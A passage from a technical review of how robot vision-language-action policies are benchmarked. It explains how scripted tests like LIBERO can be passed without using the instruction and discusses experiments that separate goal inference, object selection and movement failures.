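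Attributes can also conflict. If one block is tall and thin and another is low and wide, "biggest first" gives one order by height and another by volume. RoboSPA has separate tasks for ranking by size and by height. Prices have the same problem. A 500-gram jar of honey at $10 costs more than a 250-gram jar at $9, but less per gram, and many shop labels show both figures. Most people who ask for "cheapest to dearest" probably mean the price on the tag, but someone deciding which jar is better value may mean the price per gram. The robot can't work out which price the person means by reading the labels more accurately.

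### How specialised policies score on RoboDojo

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks in five groups, which Chen and colleagues call dimensions. Twelve tasks test Generalization, eight test Precision, eight test Long-Horizon work, six test Memory, and eight are Open tasks. The training data include 100 demonstrations for each task in the first four groups and none for the Open tasks. The Open tasks require new combinations of skills that appear in the training data, such as grasping and stacking.

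The eight Open tasks are:

- pushing three blocks into a straight row with a set square
- completing an equation that lacks a number or an operator
- stacking blocks in a stated order of colours
- lifting a named object by 10 centimetres
- sorting unfamiliar objects into baskets by category
- taking from a conveyor the object shown in a picture
- putting tools into their matching slots in a toolbox
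- pouring liquid from several bottles into the bowls that the instruction specifies.

The sorting task, `classify_objects_by_language`, is the counterpart of the Long-Horizon task `classify_objects`, but its instruction specifies which category goes in the left, middle and right baskets, so only one of the six arrangements is correct. A policy that sorted perfectly but chose the baskets at random would pass one time in six.

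Chen and colleagues trained most policies three times from different random starting points and tested each version 50 times per task, for a total of 150 trials per task. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the 30 policies. The last row shows the results for expert human operators who controlled the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment.

| Policy | Generalization | Precision | Long-Horizon | Memory | Open |
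|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.4 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| Spatial Forcing | 9.3 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| X-VLA | 6.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| X-WAM | 3.3 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Human operators | 87.8 | 64.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 79.8 |

π0.5 has the best Open score of all 30 policies, and its 1.7% amounts to about 20 successes in 1,200 trials. The human operators succeeded in almost 80% of their trials, so the tasks are possible with this robot. They had also helped to build the training data and had more than 1,000 hours of practice each, so an ordinary person would probably do less well.

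Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies can't reliably connect the meaning of an open-ended instruction to suitable movements. The scores are consistent with that, but they aren't good evidence about implicit goals in particular, because most of the Open tasks state the goal outright. Only the equation, picture and toolbox tasks clearly require the robot to work out from the scene which object goes where.

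Because π0.5 averaged 1.67% over eight tasks, it can't have succeeded more than about 13% of the time on any one of them, even if it failed completely on the other seven. This limit also applies to lifting a named object, which requires no rule. A policy that rarely lifts the right object has little chance to show whether it could sort a table full of objects.

Training on the task itself doesn't guarantee success either. RoboDojo's real-robot tests include a simpler version of `classify_objects`, with two categories and two baskets. None of the ten policies tested on it earned even partial credit, while the human operators succeeded every time.

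Even this result is weak evidence of whether the policies understood the sorting rule, because trouble with the movements could account for much of the failure. π0.5 had a success rate of only 3.3% across all six tasks on that robot model. On another robot model, it succeeded in one trial out of ten at putting objects into a single basket, which required no sorting.

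## How scripted benchmarks let a robot ignore the instruction

Current policies fail RoboDojo's Open tasks so often that it is hard to tell from their scores whether they understood the request. LIBERO, a simulated test, has the opposite problem, because the best policies nearly always succeed. *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on a world action model, reports a success rate of 98.2% on LIBERO and lists 98.6% as the best reported result. LIBERO is a *scripted benchmark*, a test with a fixed list of tasks, each with a set phrase that names the object and the destination. A policy that ignores the phrase can still succeed, and it then gets the same score as one that follows it.

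### Scene entropy

*Scene entropy* is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees the table but doesn't know the instruction:

H(Z | o) = −Σ p(z | o) · log₂ p(z | o)

A benchmark's scene entropy is the average entropy of its scenes. Here p(z | o) is how often *z* is the goal in the benchmark's scene *o*, which can differ greatly from how often a person might ask for it there.

Suppose a test asks a robot to put one of four items in a basket: the soap, the honey, the tea or the tomatoes. In one version, each item has its own table layout, so the tester always asks for the soap in the first layout, the honey in the second, and so on. The scene entropy is 0 bits because the layout alone determines the task. A policy can learn which item goes with which layout and score 100% without using the instruction.

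In another version, all four items stand in the same layout every time, and the tester asks for each equally often. The scene entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a policy ignores the words and picks item *z* with probability q(z), its chance of picking the right one is

Σ q(z) · ¼ = ¼

whatever the values of q(z), so it scores at most 25% even if it never drops anything.

Entropy alone doesn't determine the highest score a policy can get while ignoring the instruction. If the tester asks for the soap 70% of the time and for each of the other items 10% of the time, the scene entropy is still 1.36 bits, but a policy that always fetches the soap scores 70%.

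Imitation learning encourages policies to ignore the instruction when the image already identifies the task, because the words then can't improve the prediction of the demonstrated movement. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives this as the reason policies trained on LIBERO neglect language. Policies can also neglect a visual cue. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, added a visual tag that identified the task to every training image. The policy never learned to use the tag, which they attribute to the instruction already supplying the same information.

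### How LIBERO and CALVIN are built

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task. A typical evaluation runs 50 trials per task (*OASIS*, 2026). *LangForce* (2026) points out that the instructions in the Goal suite are highly repetitive. Most ask the robot to put an object in or on a receptacle. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only in small ways, such as slightly different starting positions.

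*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) examines the files that define the tasks. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the starting arrangement differs. The Object suite has ten scenes with one task each, and every task is to put some item in a basket. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene. The Long suite spreads ten longer tasks over nine scenes, so only two tasks share a scene.

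Guo and colleagues calculated the scene entropy of each suite, counting each starting arrangement in Spatial as a separate scene. The ceilings in the last column follow from the same counts.

| Suite | Tasks | Scenes | Scene entropy (bits) | Ceiling without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Object | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Goal | 10 | 1 | 3.322 | 10% |
| Long | 10 | 9 | 0.200 | 90% |

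When all tasks are equally frequent, the highest score a policy can get while ignoring the instruction is the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks. LIBERO as a whole has 30 scenes and 40 tasks, so such a policy could score up to 75%.

CALVIN, another common simulated test, has four tabletop environments, 34 short tasks such as lifting a block, and about 24 hours of training data from people operating the robot freely. The robot attempts 1,000 chains of five commands, and its score is the average number of commands it completes per chain. It carries out each chain in a single environment, so it can't tell from the picture alone which command comes next. But the list of tasks is fixed, so a policy can still treat each instruction as a label for one of 34 routines.

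### Taking the words away

Researchers can measure how much a policy depends on the instruction by deleting it. In *DeRail* (2026), several policies without the instruction kept a substantial part of their success on the other LIBERO suites, but scores on Goal ranged from 1.6% to 12.8%. Replacing the camera images with a uniform picture reduced performance much more, with every policy averaging 1.9% or less. When Xie, Yao and colleagues removed language from a small policy in *TurboVLA* (2026), its LIBERO average fell from 97.6% to 68.5%, not far below the 75% ceiling. The largest drop was again on Goal.

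When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced each instruction with a generic command such as "do something", π0 coped less well, averaging only 26%, with 43.4% on Object and 2.2% on Goal. π0 may have relied on the words more than it needed to. Or the unfamiliar phrase may have disrupted its movements, in which case the low score doesn't show that it understood the original instructions.

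In a more revealing experiment, Xie and Alanwar replaced the instruction with one from another task. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that scores about 97% on LIBERO. It carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials in scenes where only the words identified the task, but in 0% where the layout also identified it. When they trained a single policy on both kinds of scene, the results were almost the same, 98% and 0%. The policy had evidently learned to use instructions only in scenes where it needed them.

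π0.5 behaved differently in the scenes where the layout identified the task. It followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%, which leaves 30% in which it did the original task. So a policy trained on low-entropy scenes doesn't always discard the words completely.

### An instruction can work as a label

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that a good score on Goal need not mean a policy understands language, even though Goal has high scene entropy. They built a small network of about 90 million parameters that could not read text. Instead of the instruction, the network received a task number, which it used to look up a code learned during training. The code started out random, so it carried no knowledge of language.

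This network scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. OpenVLA, an early VLA nearly 80 times larger, scored 84.7%, 88.4%, 79.2% and 53.7%. From several saved versions of their network, Jiang and colleagues chose the one that scored best on the test itself, which LIBERO's rules allow. The final versions averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the chosen ones, so this choice explains only a small part of the result.

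Unlike the policies with deleted instructions, the network was told which task to perform. The result shows that on LIBERO the instruction only has to tell the known tasks apart. The test would be just as easy if the tester replaced "put the bowl on the plate" with "task 7" throughout. Such a network has no code for a new request, so it couldn't attempt one.

On CALVIN, the network completed an average of 3.24 out of five commands in an environment it hadn't been trained in, compared with 4.78 for the best reported policy. It did much worse than the best policies on three other simulated tests. On RoboTwin 2.0, it scored about 60%, compared with about 96%. The network was also smaller than its rivals and lacked their robot pretraining, so that gap doesn't prove that RoboTwin 2.0 requires language. It succeeded in only 44% to 55% of trials at ranking blocks by colour, even though the order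 never changes and a label is enough.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for policies that had adapted too closely to a narrow test. In CALVIN's training data, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always starts them in the same positions. Drawing new positions from the training range lowered X-VLA's average from 4.17 commands to 3.14. Two older policies also fell, from 3.24 to 2.50 and from 2.37 to 1.87. The instructions did not change, so these drops show that the policies relied on the blocks' positions, but not that they ignored the instructions.

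One experiment changed the instruction in SimplerEnv, a simulated test that imitates real robot set-ups. The official instruction is to put a green block on a yellow one, and the altered version reversed the colours. Both orders appear in the real-robot data commonly used for training. Success fell from 20.8% to 9.7% for one policy and from 25.3% to 16.0% for another. The two stronger policies showed no clear change, going from 59.7% to 53.1% and from 44.8% to 47.6%. Not all VLAs therefore ignore instructions, at least when the training data include the same blocks with both instructions.

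Small gains on LIBERO are weak evidence even of better movement. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Using the published averages, they could establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claims to have beaten the previous best score, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The other gains may still be real.

### Harder versions of LIBERO

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the 40 LIBERO tasks into 10,030 variants. Each variant changes one of seven things: the object layout, the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background or the noise in the images. The team tested ten models without further training. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera angle changed and to 37.2% when the starting pose changed, but only to 81.5% when the wording changed. Under the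 same three changes, π0's fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, 6.6% and 61.0%.

Averaged over the models, the new wording caused the second-smallest drop, about 25 points. This is weak evidence of language understanding, because rewording leaves the goal the same, and a policy that ignores the instruction is unaffected wherever the scene alone determines the task. Fei and colleagues therefore tried a blank instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Object suite hardly changed. They report a significant loss only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with other experiments in which policies' scores on the Goal suite collapsed without an instruction. Their Object result agrees with those experiments, so it is safer to rely on.

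They also kept the Object scenes and asked for a different item, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots still tended to fetch the original item. Both tasks were physically possible in the scene, but the training data for that scene included instructions for only one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, around this kind of conflict and found the same reliance on visual shortcuts in simulation and on real robots.

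Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% on the language variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% overall and 83.9% on the language variants for a policy trained only on the original LIBERO data, but cautions that this doesn't show the policy understands all variations in language. The same caution applies to *ΔWAM*, because the language variants change the phrasing but not the task.

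*LIBERO-X* changes the training data as well as the test. Wang and colleagues recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene, compared with 2.6 in the original LIBERO by their count. If all 600 tasks were equally frequent, a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed in at most one trial in six. The tasks also depend on finer details, such as which of three bowls is the largest or which plate is nearest to the robot.

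The test has five levels, and each keeps the changes from the one before. The first level moves objects a little, and the second moves them a lot. The third changes the structure of the scene, for instance by swapping the target with its destination. The fourth adds unfamiliar and confusing objects, and the fifth rewords the instruction. The policies' performance fell considerably as the changes accumulated. Combining changes resembles a real home more closely than making one change at a time, but a low score at the fifth level isn't enough to tell how much of the failure comes from the rewording.

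### Scenes with many possible tasks

Guo and colleagues designed *RoboFollow* so that a policy must use the instruction in both training and testing. Its 75 tasks share only six kinds of starting scene. Four of these scenes have 16 tasks each, and the other two have seven and four. The scene entropy is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO. If all tasks were equally frequent, a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed in at most 6 ÷ 75 = 8% of trials.

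The tasks fall into four families. One concerns positions, such as "the block to the right of the red ball". Another combines colour, size and shape, and a third specifies the movement's route and the object's final orientation. The fourth contains the conditions, negations and sequences described earlier. Guo and colleagues kept the objects simple and the movements short, and tested only movements found in the training data, so a policy is less likely to fail merely because it can't perform the motion.

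Each family has four kinds of trial. In the first, the scene and instruction are as in training. In the second, the instruction stays the same but objects change places, so "the block to the right of the red ball" is somewhere else. In the third, the scene stays the same but the instruction combines familiar words in a new way, such as "red cube" when the training data used both words but never together. In the fourth, both the scene and the instruction change.

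The researchers trained seven VLAs and two world action models on 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows the intent score, which measures correct choices, for six of these nine policies. Scores are percentages averaged over the four families.

| Policy | As in training | New layout | New instruction | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 36.1 |
| π0 | 93.6 | 43.5 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
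| ACoT-VLA | 92.7 | 46.5 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| Motus (WAM) | 67.7 | 29.7 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Some policies failed completely in ways the averages don't show. In the family about positions, π0 scored 98.2% on familiar scenes and 0.0% after the objects changed places, and five other policies also scored zero. Random guessing would have been right occasionally, so a score of zero suggests that the policies had tied each phrase to a fixed spot on the table and kept reaching for it.

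π0.5 completed 98.8% of the familiar tasks about positions with the instruction, but only 6.3% with an empty one, almost exactly the one in 16 expected by chance. So π0.5 used the words, but largely the way Jiang and colleagues' network used its task numbers.

OpenVLA-OFT's low scores are harder to interpret. The model did badly even on scenes and instructions from the training data, so its training may have failed.

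Guo and colleagues then tried several remedies on the 16 tasks about colour, size and shape. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's intent score in every condition but left the gap between familiar and new instructions at about 55 points. Training on five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised the score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the scene and the instruction were new, but made almost no difference to new instructions in the familiar scene.

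They also built a policy on a VLM that answered 19 out of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the VLM inside π0.5 answered three. The new policy still chose correctly in only 31.1% of trials with new instructions. Adding questions about images to its training didn't help. Neither did LangForce, a training method meant to strengthen the instruction's influence, although its developers report 99.4% on LIBERO's Goal suite. Amplifying the instruction's effect while π0.5 was running lowered its scores. None of these experiments increased the variety of layouts in the training data, and Guo and colleagues leave open the possibility that doing so would help.

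A small trial on a real robot had a similar result. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training data and 6 of 40 with new instructions. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the new tasks may simply have been harder.

*JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger real-robot test with 11 tasks that share objects, containers and movements. In four tasks the robot hands an object to the person, in five it places a toy car in a box or food on a plate, and in the other two it sorts toys or wipes the table. The training data have 80 demonstrations for each handover task and 150 for every other task. A policy that defaults to the most frequent behavior in its training data will therefore tend to put the object away when the person has asked for it.

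One policy, a world action model that also receives generated pictures of the finished task, succeeded in 87.3% of trials under familiar conditions, 74.5% with extra objects on the table and 80.9% with reworded instructions. The better of π0 and Fast-WAM in each setting scored 10.0, 27.3 and 14.5 points lower, respectively. Some of the reworded instructions resemble those for a different task, so a robot that responds to a familiar phrase can take the wrong action.

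The sorting task comes closest to involving an implicit goal. Its demonstrations show cars going into the box and bread onto the plate. Some trials with extra objects include kinds of object absent from these demonstrations, to test whether the policy has learned to separate food from everything else. Sorting is only one of 11 tasks, so the overall success rates mainly reflect requests that name the object.

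### What a fair test of goal inference needs

An implicit-goal task should require both the instruction and the scene. Suppose a robot must arrange four goods in a row, following either "cheapest to most expensive" or "most expensive to cheapest", with one of two sets of price tags. If the tags are chosen so that the four combinations have four different correct orders, a policy that ignores either the instruction or the prices can be right at most half the time. With many sets of tags, a policy that ignores the prices would be right only about 1 time in 24.

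Such a test should meet these conditions:

- Each scene allows several tasks, about equally often, and no arrangement satisfies two of them.
- The tester also runs the policy with an empty instruction and publishes that score.
- Some trials change the instruction but not the scene, so that the correct arrangement changes.
- Some trials use a rule that the training data never contained.
- The score depends on the final arrangement, and every arrangement the person would accept counts as a success.

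An empty instruction is unusual, so a low score like π0's with "do something" can be hard to interpret. A useful second control is a familiar instruction for the wrong task. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark with widely varying scenes, gave π0.5 random instructions from the benchmark's list. The policy's success rate dropped substantially, and it succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

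The test needs new rules because a policy can learn a separate routine for every rule in the training data. If those data include rows ordered by price and rows ordered by weight, the test could ask for a row ordered by price per gram. Rephrasing "cheapest to dearest" wouldn't be enough, since that tests whether the policy recognises a paraphrase. *RoboFollow* meets the first three conditions, and its new combinations of words meet part of the fourth. But most of its instructions describe the object by colour or position, so the robot has little of the goal left to infer.

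Guo and colleagues argue that scoring only the final arrangement can penalise a policy that chose correctly but then made a mistake in execution, or reward one that reached the right state through wrong steps. They therefore score intent and execution separately, and reserve 20% of the score for finishing without unrelated movements. But the person who asked for the row still cares mainly about whether the robot made it, so a sensible compromise is to base the success rate on the final arrangement and publish the intent score beside it to help explain the failures.

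### What scripted tests are good for

LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites are useful for studying motor skill because their scenes make the task obvious, so a failure is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the request. A policy that drops the bowl in these suites will also drop the honey when asked to arrange items in a row by price, however well it reads the labels.

Scripted tests also make designs easy to compare. Xie, Yao and colleagues used LIBERO to show that a policy with 0.2 billion parameters could match much larger ones while choosing its movements in about 31 milliseconds. They argue that a policy needs little reasoning when the instruction already specifies the skill, and LIBERO is a reasonable test of that claim.

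The results are also repeatable. Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions for LIBERO the same way as the official ones and ran 10,000 trials per policy. The success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. They recommend the existing benchmarks for debugging, quick experiments and comparison with a team's own earlier versions. They also point out that a high score doesn't count against a policy, since one that understands language would do well on LIBERO too.

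In some real jobs, the scene almost completely determines the task. A factory robot that always moves the same part from a tray to a machine performs just as well if it ignores the instruction, and a scripted test measures what its owner needs to know. At a kitchen table, however, people ask for different things in front of the same objects, so a robot needs the instruction to know what to do.

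## Where failures arise between the instruction and the movement

A robot that fails to line up four goods by price may have worked out the wrong order, reached for the wrong item, or dropped one. A test that scores only the finished row counts all of these as the same failure, though each needs a different fix. Several experiments from 2026 separate these causes, mostly by holding one part of the task fixed while changing another.

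### Splitting a success rate into stages

Let *I* mean that the robot infers the right goal, *S* that it selects the right object, and *M* that the movement works. If success requires all three, the rules of probability give

P(success) = P(I) · P(S | I) · P(M | I, S)

P(S | I) is the share of correct selections among trials in which the robot inferred the right goal. The later factors are conditional because the stages can affect one another. For example, dim light makes labels harder to read and jars harder to grasp, so both problems may occur in the same trials.

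In the price example, a robot that read each number correctly 95% of the time got all seven right in about 70% of trials. Suppose that it then always reaches for the correct item, and that each of the four placements works 90% of the time. Its success rate is

0.70 × 1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.46

The tester can't tell from the overall score which step caused the failures. A robot that read every number correctly but placed each item successfully only 82% of the time would also score about 46%. So would one that never dropped anything but read each number correctly only 89.5% of the time. More practice at grasping would help only the first robot.

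The formula does not account for luck, since a robot that infers nothing can still pick the right one of *N* objects in 1/*N* of trials by guessing. An end-to-end policy may also have no separate step for inferring the goal. Experimenters therefore rely on outward signs, such as the text a model writes or the object the robot grasps, and compare the results with chance.

### The right answer and the wrong block

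*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the movement the same in every trial and changes only what the robot has to work out. The robot receives a multiple-choice question and sees one lettered block for each answer. It must pick up the right block and put it in a grey zone. The positions of the blocks and the letters assigned to the answers change from trial to trial, so no block or place is right more often than another.

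The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems and general knowledge, each with either four or ten choices. The team fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations of correct answers, using 500 arithmetic questions, 7,473 word problems and 10,000 general knowledge questions. They then ran 500 trials with new questions for each of the six versions.

They recorded how often the robot grasped any answer block (*G*) and how often it succeeded with the correct one (*T*). From these they calculated a selection score:

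(T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The selection score is 0 for choosing at random and 1 for always choosing correctly. On four-choice arithmetic, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of trials and succeeded in 32.8%, so 33.5% of its grasps were correct, for a score of 0.11. The table shows averages over the six versions for five of the nine policies, with the selection score multiplied by 100.

| Policy | Grasped any block (%) | Succeeded (%) | Selection score |
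|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| π0 | 98.4 | 12.7 | −5.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1 | 12.6 | −5.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 11.1 | −7.2 |
| DexVLA | 40.4 | 6.5 | −3.4 |

A robot that always grasped a block but chose it at random would average 17.5%. π0.5 beats that by about four points, and the other policies score below it. DexVLA also has trouble grasping, which can't be seen from its success rate alone. It is unclear why some policies score below chance, since even a policy that always went for the same letter should score about zero.

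When Yu and colleagues replaced the lettered blocks with toy cars, playing cards and shoes, π0.5 grasped an object in 96.8% of trials but succeeded in only 21.2%, so the blocks do not explain the failures.

They also trained a model to write out its reasoning and name the block before moving. It averaged 16.0%, compared with 10.7% for QwenGR00T, their baseline policy. In about 90% of the arithmetic trials where the model grasped a block but failed the task, its written answer was correct but the arm took the wrong block. Wrong reasoning accounted for about 7% and bad placement for about 4%. Judged by its text, the model usually inferred the goal, and most of these failures arose between writing the answer and choosing the block.

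The test can't separate those two steps for the policies that output no text. Yu and colleagues chose questions that a small language model, Qwen3-4B, mostly answers correctly. But π0 and π0.5 use a different base model, PaliGemma, and may never have been able to do the sums.

### References that leave out the name

People often refer back to something instead of naming it again. *RoboIRGBench* has 40 variants of 11 simulated tasks, with four kinds of reference:

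- In a *direct* reference, the person says that the red cubes are their favourite, then asks the robot to put "one of them" into the bin.
- A *reasoned* reference needs a further step, such as picking a colour that the person did not mention, or repeating an action one time fewer than a number mentioned earlier.
- A *spatial* reference is a phrase like "the cube there", after the person has mentioned a landmark.
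- A *contextual* reference is a direct one with distracting talk between the first mention and the request.

Most of the policies have some form of memory, because the robot may need to recall what it saw or heard. FrameS-Modul adds a sample of earlier camera images to π0.5. GroundSG-QwenVL adds an external VLM that writes each next step and specifies where to carry it out. MemER retrieves useful past moments and also uses an external VLM. The table gives average success rates in per cent, from 150 trials per task.

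| Policy | Explicit | Direct | Reasoned | Contextual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.7 | 21.2 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| FrameS-Modul | 45.8 | 29.8 | 16.9 | 22.7 | 19.9 |
| GroundSG-QwenVL | 37.0 | 36.2 | 26.1 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| MemER | 42.9 | 32.7 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 26.3 |

Memory of past images doubled π0.5's success with explicit instructions, but most of the benefit disappeared when the instruction became indirect. With reasoned references, the lead of FrameS-Modul, the version with memory, over plain π0.5 shrank from 23 points to 3. On a task of picking up cubes a set number of times, its success fell from 90% to 13% with a direct reference, although it had the same record of what had happened. That record is evidently not enough if the policy can't connect "that many times" to a number.

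The external VLM in GroundSG-QwenVL almost eliminated the loss with direct references but helped less with the other kinds. The spatial column understates the loss because it covers only seven of the 11 tasks. On those seven, GroundSG-QwenVL averaged 43.2% with explicit instructions and MemER averaged 55.3%, so their spatial losses are about 18 and 29 points.

On three of the tasks, replacing the Qwen VLM in GroundSG with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised average success from 38.9% to 54.4% with reasoned references, from 35.1% to 51.3% with contextual ones and from 15.6% to 42.2% with spatial ones. Success with direct references stayed at about 49%. Gemini averaged 55.3% with explicit instructions, still 13 points higher than with spatial references.

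The averages don't show that the explicit results changed in opposite directions on different tasks. Gemini raised success from 4% to 50% on a swinging task but lowered it from 88% to 52% on the cube-counting task, so a better VLM does not automatically produce better steps for a given controller.

To test whether the references caused the failures, the developers kept the surrounding talk and replaced only the indirect phrase, such as changing "the cube there" to "the cube at the far right". Success rose in many tasks. Results were mixed for reasoned references, and spelling out the phrase sometimes lowered success. This is understandable for numbers, because "one time fewer than three" still requires a subtraction.

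On a real arm, the policies π0.5 and FrameS-Modul each had to put a roll of tape into a green or a purple box. Each succeeded in nine of ten trials with explicit instructions and in nine of ten with direct references. When the instruction identified the box by excluding a colour, both failed all ten trials. Random guessing would have succeeded about half the time, so chance is unlikely to explain these failures. The policies may have chosen whichever colour the instruction mentioned. They had trained only on explicit instructions, in which the mentioned colour was always the right one.

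### Counting which object moves first

What a robot touches can show that it chose the wrong object. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 48 simulated scenes from the objects and skills in RoboTwin 2.0 and tested 12 policies in them. The policies had trained on demonstrations of RoboTwin's original tasks but not of the new scenes. In 11 of the scenes, the robot has to pick one object from several, and the policies failed 9,587 of 13,200 trials. In 84.6% of these failures, the robot moved a wrong object by more than 5 centimetres. In 3.0% it moved only the right one, and in 12.4% it moved neither.

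To check whether the robot was grasping wrong objects or only knocking them over on its way to the right one, the team reran 2,400 trials and recorded the gripper. The gripper grasped a wrong object in 83% of the failed trials and 5.8% of the successful ones.

A success rate doesn't show how a robot failed. In two scenes the rate was below 10%, but the failures differed. When the target was a block on a plate, the robot moved only a wrong object in 71.8% of failures. When the target was a block behind a can, it moved nothing in 60.1% of failures. In the first scene the robot mainly had trouble selecting the right object, while in the second it may have had trouble reaching it.

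Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice depended on the instruction. They restored the same starting state several times and asked for a different object each time. They also ran each state with an empty instruction to find the policy's default choice. A policy passes a state only if it moves the requested object first under every instruction that names one, so a policy that always moves the same object first can't pass.

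Ten policies passed 39 of 1,000 states, or 3.9%. Choosing at random, without the instruction, would pass 16%. The policies did worse than random because they moved the same object first in 68% of states, whatever the instruction. An agent based on GPT-6, a general-purpose model, passed 44 of 50 states, so the requests were clear enough to follow. The 3.9% excludes X-VLA, which receives task names instead of instructions, and π0, which could barely perform RoboTwin's own tasks.

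This habit makes ordinary success rates in these scenes misleading. The policies succeeded in 77.0% of trials when the instruction specified the smaller block, which they tended to pick anyway, but in only 1.2% when it specified the block on the plate. On three training tasks, they tended to pick the object that was handled first in the demonstrations. RoboTwin's block tasks each have one fixed goal, so their scene entropy is zero and the policies never had to use the instruction to choose between goals.

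Two checks make other explanations less likely. Nine of the ten policies succeeded in at least 70% of trials on at least nine of the ten related training tasks, so they mostly had the necessary skills. The failure also occurred in unchanged training scenes. Five of the six policies tested there never moved the blue block first when asked for it, in a combined 100 trials, while the sixth, π0.5, did so in 15 of 20.

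Training on RoboTwin doesn't always have this effect. In a scene with three colours, LingBot-VA passed all ten starting states and π0.5 passed six. Across all ten scenes, though, the pass rates were only 17% for LingBot-VA and 8% for π0.5.

With the world action model Motus, the error already appears in the predicted images. Li and colleagues could identify the target in 77 of 80 predicted videos. In all 77, the robot later touched the object that the video showed it approaching. That object was the wrong one in 46 cases, where the arm correctly carried out a plan that had the wrong target.

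### When the choice is right and the movement fails

A separate experiment in *MANIPSCOPE* measured the last stage. Five policies and two general-purpose models made 315 attempts at nine tasks that identify the object by its properties. In 50 attempts (15.9%), the robot touched the right object first but didn't finish the task.

Touching the right object first is an imperfect sign that the robot chose it, since the gripper may brush against it by accident. On the six tasks that involve picking something up, 47 of 210 attempts failed after the robot touched the right object first. Counting only attempts in which that object moved at least 5 centimetres reduces this to 39. Either way, movement failed after an apparently correct choice in about a fifth of the 210 attempts.

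A more direct test is to have a separate model select the object and leave only the movement to the policy, DM0.5. In three scenes with ten starting states each, the pair passed seven, six and three of them, respectively. DM0.5 alone passed none. The pair still failed on seven starting states in the third scene, so selecting the object was not the only difficulty.

### How much one word can change

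In the same kitchen, people who say "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate" usually want the same thing. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 succeeded in 100% of simulated LIBERO trials with the first phrase and 2% with the second. More common wording did not always work better. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with "fire up the stove" and 6% with "turn on the stove".

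In a simulation of real-robot tasks, a version of π0 put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of trials when the instruction called it purple and 8% when it didn't. In another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 percentage points. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points. This version of π0 had already trained on reworded instructions, so some variety in training doesn't remove this sensitivity to wording.

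A search through hundreds of phrases will find some large differences by luck. With 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 and a 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 21 pairs should pass by chance. Watts and Cui found significant differences in 44% of pairs on tasks from π0.5's last stage of training, but in 5% of pairs on other tasks, the rate expected by chance.

Convoluted instructions produced a similar pattern. They lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks from its last stage of training but made no clear difference on other tasks, where it succeeded about half the time regardless of wording. The policy may respond to wording only where training has taught it to.

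Good wording can also compensate for unfamiliar objects. For each of 12 tasks, Watts and Cui had a VLM propose 48 phrases over three rounds, using the scores of earlier phrases to improve later ones. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with nouns missing from its training data than on tasks with familiar nouns. With the best phrase for each task, the gap was 3 points.

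### Rewriting the request or retraining the policy

Watts and Cui used these patterns to change the instruction before it reached the robot. They scored 5,453 combinations of task and phrase, and a language model condensed the results into lists of 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep "plate" instead of "dish", and another is to change "onto" to "on". Before the robot moves, a language model uses these rules to rewrite each instruction once. The rewrite takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds and leaves the policy unchanged.

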